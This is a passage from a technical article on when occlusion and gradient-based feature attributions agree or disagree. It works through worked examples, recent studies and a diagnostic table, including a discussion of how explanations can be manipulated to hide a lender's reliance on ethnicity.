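| Cardiovascular | 0.27 | 0.28 | 84% |
| General | 0.29 | 0.17 | 6% |

The mean Jaccard index for occlusion and gradient × input is 0.29, the value for two sets of 20 distinct tokens that share nine. Some of the sets must have been smaller, since two sets of 20 cannot produce the reported 0.368 or 0.238. Two random sets of 20 from a 200-token abstract would share two tokens on average, for an index of about 0.05. The two methods therefore agree far more than chance, but about half of each list is missing from the other.

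Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude from the full set of pairs that methods from the same family agree most and that agreement falls where the model is unreliable. Neither conclusion fits occlusion and gradient × input very well. Occlusion agreed slightly more with gradient × input than with SHAP (0.25) or LIME (0.23), which also work by altering the input. In the general category, where the model was nearly always wrong, occlusion and gradient × input overlapped as much as usual, while the overlap between LIME and occlusion fell to 0.04. With only one abstract per category, any of these differences could be due to the choice of text.

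The comparison also breaks three of the conditions for a fair one. Occlusion explained a probability, while gradient × input explained a logit. Occlusion replaced each token with a mask, while gradient × input multiplies the slope by the token's own embedding and so has a zero baseline. Ranking by absolute value discarded the signs that both methods had computed. As the two-number embedding showed, mismatched baselines alone can cause disagreement on a linear model. The figure of 0.29 therefore combines the effects of the network's nonlinearity and the set-up, which cannot be separated afterwards. A more informative comparison would explain the logit with both methods, multiply the slope by the difference between the token and mask embeddings, and report signed correlations over a few hundred abstracts.

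### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

The same approximation is useful inside a model. To find which components matter, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record the change in the output. This is occlusion with an activation as the feature and its value on the other input as the baseline, and it takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects by multiplying the slope at each activation by the difference between its two values, which requires one run on each input and one backward pass. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of this kind with other ways of ranking components on a benchmark of four language models. Their reference was their own method, which learns which components a task needs. The rankings from replacing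 activations were close to this reference. Those from the weaker gradient methods agreed with it on the attention heads, which move information between tokens, but clearly disagreed on the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Researchers could therefore use the gradient to shortlist components, which avoids most of the runs, and still replace activations in the MLP blocks, since there is only one per layer.

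## Judging what agreement shows

Suppose occlusion and gradient × input return almost the same number for every feature of an input, with the score and baseline properly matched. If the score is linear over every occlusion step, this has to happen. But it can also happen when the score is not linear. On the cubic $t^3 - 2t^2$ at $t = 1$, the methods agreed only because the slope at the input happened to equal the average slope. How much agreement is worth depends on what the user wants to conclude from it. For any hypothesis $H$, Bayes' rule gives

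$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid H)}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the user initially gives a 20% probability to the score being linear over the occlusion steps, and thinks that 5% of nonlinear scores would produce such a close match between occlusion and gradient attributions by coincidence. Linearity guarantees a match, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. The odds of linearity rise from 1:4 to 5:1, and its probability from 20% to 83%.

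Now let $H$ be the hypothesis that the baseline suits the user's question. On a linear model the two methods agree whatever the baseline, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement is no evidence for or against $H$. It is also no evidence about whether the highlighted features are related to the target, because many attribution methods give weight to suppressor variables (*Explainable AI needs formalization*).

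Two methods check each other best when their errors have different causes. Occlusion and gradient × input use the same score and baseline, so a bad choice of either distorts both results in the same way. If the model is linear between the original and occluded inputs, the average slope measured by occlusion equals the slope at the input, and computing it both ways doesn't help show whether it answers the question.

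### Two features that can replace each other

Two smoke detectors send signals $x_1$ and $x_2$ to one alarm, which reaches full volume when the signals add up to 1:

$$f = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

During a fire, both signals are 1.2 and the alarm is at full volume. With a zero baseline, the methods give:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-feature occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
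| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

This agreement follows from local linearity. Written as a ReLU network, the score is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. The pre-activation is −1.4 at the input and −0.2 after either signal goes to zero, so the unit stays off and both features pass the activation-pattern check. The zeros are correct, because disconnecting either detector alone would leave the alarm just as loud. But disconnecting both lowers the score from 1 to 0, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that neither detector matters.

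Integrated Gradients gives a more useful answer here because it starts with both signals at 0 and raises them together. The score's slope with respect to each signal is 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that, so each detector gets credit for the first 0.5 of its signal. A single run on the all-baseline input also reveals the problem, without Integrated Gradients. The score there is 0, so complete attributions would have to add up to 1, but the occlusion and gradient attributions add up to 0.

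*Sum-of-Parts (2023)* argues that attributions to individual features fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead. If the two detectors are treated as one feature, occlusion gives the pair a score of 1, while gradient × input still gives it 0 because the slopes are zero at the input. Grouping the detectors therefore makes the two methods disagree where they had agreed exactly, even though the model and input haven't changed.

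Confident classifiers produce a smooth version of this problem. Suppose a class has a probability of $\text{sigmoid}(12x_1 + 12x_2 - 6)$ and both features are 1, so the probability is almost 1. Setting one feature to zero lowers it by only 0.0025, and gradient × input gives about 0.0000002, so both attributions would be invisible on an ordinary heatmap. Setting both features to zero lowers the probability by 0.9975. Explaining the logit instead fixes this case, because both methods then give 12 for each feature, and setting both to zero lowers the logit by exactly 24. Changing the score doesn't help if the saturation happens inside the network, as with the alarm.

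### Two models with the same predictions

In the next example, the attributions are nonzero and complete, and all three methods agree on them. A dataset contains the same measurement in two columns, so $x_1 = x_2$ in every row. Two linear models fit it equally well:

| Input | $f = x_1 + x_2$ | $f = 11x_1 - 9x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −9 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 11 |

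At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, occlusion, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all give attributions of 1 and 1 for the first model, and 11 and −9 for the second. Each pair correctly describes its model. But a user who reads them as facts about the measurement would conclude from the first model that the second column raises the score, and from the second model that this column lowers the score. No test on real data can settle which conclusion is right, because the models differ only on inputs that never occur, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0), which occlusion uses.

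The trained model can depend on the starting weights. For the squared error against a target $y$, the slope of the loss is $2(f - y)x_1$ for the first weight and $2(f - y)x_2$ for the second. These slopes are equal whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount and their difference never changes. If the weights start equal, training ends at (1, 1), and if the first starts 20 above the second, it ends at (11, −9). A small penalty on large weights would favour (1, 1), because its squared weights add up to 2 rather than 202.

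Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compare ranking two collinear features to a coin flip and propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. If each feature is equally likely to start with the larger weight, the average would approach 1 for each in this example. That average fairly summarizes the models that fit the data, but it may not describe the model in use.

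*Signal or noise?* trained networks on the same heart recordings with different random seeds. All of them classified well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper notes that functionally equivalent models should have similar attributions. However, two models can perform well on the same data without being functionally equivalent, as the two linear models show, so the low correlation may reflect real differences between the networks.

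### Models of different types

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP attributions from four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The models had average accuracies between 79% and 83%. The comparison covered 93,510 pairs and used only inputs for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total.

The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. About 77% of pairs also had different sets of top three features. For 200 people in a census dataset, marital status, relationship and occupation mostly ranked highest for one of the tree models, while education, sex and age tended to rank highest for the logistic regression. A fairness auditor could therefore flag sex as a concern or miss it, depending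 on which model they explained.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a controlled test, Thackshanaramana trained the same kind of XGBoost tree model twice with different seeds, got a correlation of exactly 1, and concluded that the type of model caused the whole gap between trees and linear models. But XGBoost uses no random sampling in its default settings, so the two runs probably produced the same model. Also, attributions explain a model's scores, which can differ greatly between two models that predict the same class. The size of the gap also depends on the explanation method. With LIME on five of the datasets, the average correlation between tree models was only 0.078 higher than that between tree and linear models, compared with 0.261 for SHAP.

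The main result is solid enough to limit what agreement can show. Agreement between occlusion and gradient × input on a network is evidence about that network's score, but it doesn't show that another network with the same accuracy would rely on the same features. To claim that, a researcher would have to train the other network and check.

### Changing an explanation without changing predictions

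A dishonest developer can exploit the same freedom. If every real input satisfies some equation $h(x) = 0$, then adding $c\,h(x)$ to the score doesn't change any predictions on real data, but adds $c$ times the slope of $h$ to the score's slope. With duplicated columns, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and $c = 10$ turns the first linear model into the second.

Suppose a lender's score contains the term $-2x_1$, where $x_1$ is 1 for members of an ethnic group. In the data, all members of the group live in one district and nobody else does, so $x_2$, which marks the district, equals $x_1$. Adding $2(x_1 - x_2)$ changes the term to $-2x_2$ but leaves every real applicant's score the same. For a member of the group, occlusion and gradient × input both attribute −2 to ethnicity before the change and 0 after it. Both methods correctly show that the new formula doesn't use the ethnicity variable, but their agreement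 doesn't show how the lender treats the group. To find that out, an auditor has to compare the scores of members and non-members.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders et al., 2020) showed that, even for a complex classifier, a developer can build a second classifier that behaves the same on the data but produces explanations the developer chooses. Sarpong and Commey list such manipulation as a well-documented failure of attribution methods.

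The comparison with occlusion does give some protection against a cruder manipulation, which changes the slope only very close to the data. Take

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 10\,\text{clip}(x_1 - x_2)$$

where clip limits its argument to between −0.01 and 0.01. On real data the extra term is zero, and elsewhere it can never change the score by more than 0.1. A ReLU network can compute it exactly. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline:

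| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 11 | −9 |
| Single-feature occlusion | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The slopes are those of the second linear model, but removing a feature has nearly the same effect as in the first. Agreement would be valuable here because it would show that the gradient doesn't come from a tiny region with unusual slopes. A developer could just as easily do the opposite and change the model only near the inputs that occlusion creates.

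One repair is to keep only the part of the slope along directions in which the data vary. In the example with duplicated columns, real inputs vary only in the direction (1, 1), and the part of (11, −9) in that direction is (1, 1). Both linear models then get the same attribution. This suits a user who cares only about inputs like those in the data, but it hides that an error in one column would change the second model's output far more than the first's.

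### Is agreement a sign of quality?

Some researchers recommend comparing explanation methods and trusting the results more where the methods agree. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface built for this purpose. It shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME attributions for a random forest next to decision rules extracted from the same model. TreeSHAP computes SHAP values from the structure of the trees.

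Kathirgamanathan and colleagues applied the interface to 1,000 German credit applicants and to 2,148 events in weather data. In the credit data, all the methods agreed that savings below 100 German marks pushed the model towards predicting a bad risk. They argue that a pattern that all the methods show is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but that agreement does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid.

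Another feature in the same dataset shows why counting the methods in agreement is risky. For instalment plans held elsewhere, the three attribution methods agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. The three methods are not really independent, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP aim to compute the same Shapley values, and KernelSHAP and LIME both fit linear functions to altered inputs. The rules don't settle the question either, because the interface counts how often a range of values appears in them, and a range can appear in many rules that barely affect predictions.

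Three specialists tried the interface on the weather data. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. Agreement between methods was judged by eye, and there were no known correct attributions to compare them with. The study therefore shows that these specialists found the comparison useful, but not that attributions are more accurate where methods agree.

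Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, make a stronger case because they prove what some kinds of agreement mean. They trace disagreements between feature-removal methods to interactions and correlated features. The full effect of a feature is what it adds when all the others are present. With a fixed baseline, this is single-feature occlusion. The pure effect is what the feature adds when all the others are absent. They prove that any difference between the full and pure effects comes from interactions.

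Their remedy is to divide the input space into regions where the effects agree. For example, suppose a model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, and $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of $x_1$, averaged over $x_2$, is zero, while the full effect is $3x_1x_2$. If the space is split by the value of $x_2$, both effects are $3x_1$ where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$.

In the data on hourly bicycle rentals, one of the most useful splits separated working days from other days. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single average effect for the hour described neither pattern. With up to three successive splits, only 2–16% of the original disagreement remained on test data, depending on the model and the methods compared. The algorithm chooses splits that reduce disagreement, so some reduction was expected, but the reduction on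 test data shows that the algorithm wasn't just fitting noise.

Herbinger and colleagues did not include gradient methods. Comparing occlusion with gradient × input detects curvature but not interactions, so comparing full and pure effects is a useful addition. For each smoke detector, the full effect is 0 and the pure effect is 1, so comparing them reveals the problem that occlusion and gradient × input missed.

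The comparison takes only one more run per feature, plus one on the all-baseline input. With three detectors instead of two, it still gives 0 and 1, whereas removing detectors in pairs would show no change, because the remaining one keeps the alarm at full volume. But it can fail too. Consider a majority vote among three features that are each 0 or 1:

$$f = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$$

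At (1, 1, 1) the score is 1. Removing one vote still leaves a majority, so every full effect is 0. One vote alone is not a majority, so every pure effect is also 0. The slopes are 0 too. The attributions all agree, but none of them identifies the source of the score. Removing two votes together would reveal this, and so would adding up the attributions, which sum to 0 although the score is 1.

### Agreement as a criterion and as a training goal

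Neely and colleagues argue against using agreement to evaluate explanations. In the smoke detector example, scoring each method by how well it matches the other two would put Integrated Gradients last, because occlusion and gradient × input agree with each other. Yet Integrated Gradients is the only one of the three that shows that the detectors matter. A new method that corrected an error shared by the old ones would also score badly.

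Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) go further than measuring agreement and train models so that their explanations agree. We can work out what this would do for occlusion and gradient × input. One could add the squares of their curvature gaps to the training loss as a penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}d_i^2\,\partial_{ii}f(\xi_i)\Big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. It pushes the score towards a straight line in each feature. A product of two features has no such curvature and incurs no penalty, and neither do the linear model with weights 11 and −9 or the lender's disguised score.

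This kind of training could still be worthwhile. If the methods agree closely on new inputs, a user can compute gradients instead of occlusion and avoid many model runs. The training may lower accuracy on tasks where the true relationship is curved. But close agreement is no longer a sign that the explanations are good, because the training produces it.

Neely and colleagues are right that agreement is not a good measure of quality, since two methods can agree on misleading attributions and a better method can disagree with both. But agreement can support narrower claims about the model. Agreement between full and pure effects is evidence that features don't interact, and agreement between occlusion and gradient × input is evidence that the score is linear over the occlusion step.

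### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Users often want to know what a model would do if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022)* proves that some attributions can be no better than random guessing for answering this. The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies the completeness and linearity axioms, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do.
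- The baseline lies outside the interval of feature values that the user is asking about.
- The possible models form a rich enough class, which neural networks easily do.

An example with two one-feature models shows why. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the question is whether the score rises or falls as the feature goes from 0.9 to 1.1. One model is $f = x$. The other rises in a straight line to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls with a slope of −1.

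| | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Score at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Single-feature occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. Suppose a user who sees the 1 answers "rising" with probability $p$. The user is then correct with probability $p$ for the first model and $1 - p$ for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever $p$ is, as they would for a coin flip.

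The theorem as stated doesn't cover occlusion, because occlusion is not complete in general. But the same argument applies. With only one feature, occlusion also equals $f(1) - f(0)$, so it cannot distinguish the two models either. Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss occlusion, so this extension is derived here.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients if the change is small enough, as the paper also shows. In the table, the sign of the slope gives the right answer for both models. But a ReLU network may keep that slope only over a tiny interval. Suppose a third model has the same scores at 0 and 1, but its slope is 1 within 0.001 of the input and −1 in the rest of the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. Its score falls from 1.098 at $x = 0.9$ to 0.902 at $x = 1.1$, yet gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give 1, as they do for the rising model. So even when all three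 methods agree, this does not show how the score behaves close to the input. Comparing activation patterns at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 would show that the input's linear region does not cover the interval.

*Sum-of-Parts* considers the theorem unsurprising, because nobody would expect a linear explanation to capture a model with many linear pieces, but the falling model has only two pieces. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that methods must disagree, but it concerns what a user can infer from the output of a single method. The theorem also doesn't make occlusion wrong about what happens when the feature goes to 0, since the score does fall by 1 in all three models.

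### From an observation to the next test

When an attribution changes with the baseline, the reason may be that the baseline has changed the question or that the score is nonlinear. One can often tell these apart without running the model again. On a linear model, moving the baseline of feature $i$ from $b_i$ to $b'_i$ lowers its contribution by exactly

$$w_i(b'_i - b_i)$$

In the investment example, replacing zero dollars with the typical customer's 90,000 lowers the first contribution from 105,000 to 10,500. The drop of 94,500 equals 1.05 × 90,000, so the new baseline has only changed the comparison. For a neural network, one can use the slope at the input in place of $w_i$ and compare the predicted drop with the change in the occlusion value. A mismatch shows that the score is nonlinear somewhere between the input and the baselines. (Gradient × input can't be used for this test, because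 its value always changes by the predicted amount.)

The table applies when both methods explain the same score and use the same features and baseline. Any mismatch in these should be fixed first.

| Observation | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The methods agree, and many values are clearly different from zero | The score is probably linear over each occlusion step | Compare activation patterns, then check whether the attributions add up to the score minus the score at the all-baseline input |
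| The methods agree because nearly all values are close to zero | Removing one feature has little effect, but a group may still matter | Remove features together; if the score is a probability, repeat with the logit |
| The methods disagree on a feature | The score is nonlinear over that feature's step; occlusion still gives the effect of removing it | Shorten the step repeatedly to find where the average slope departs from the slope at the input |
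| Removing features together changes the score by more or less than the sum of their attributions | If the attributions come from occlusion, the features interact; if they come from gradient × input, curvature may also be the cause | Repeat with occlusion values, then measure the interactions or treat the features as one group |
| Occlusion changes with the baseline by the predicted amount | The attribution answers a different question, and there is no sign of nonlinearity | Choose the baseline that fits the user's question and report it |
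| Occlusion changes with the baseline by some other amount | The score is nonlinear between the input and at least one of the baselines | Check the activation patterns over each occlusion step |
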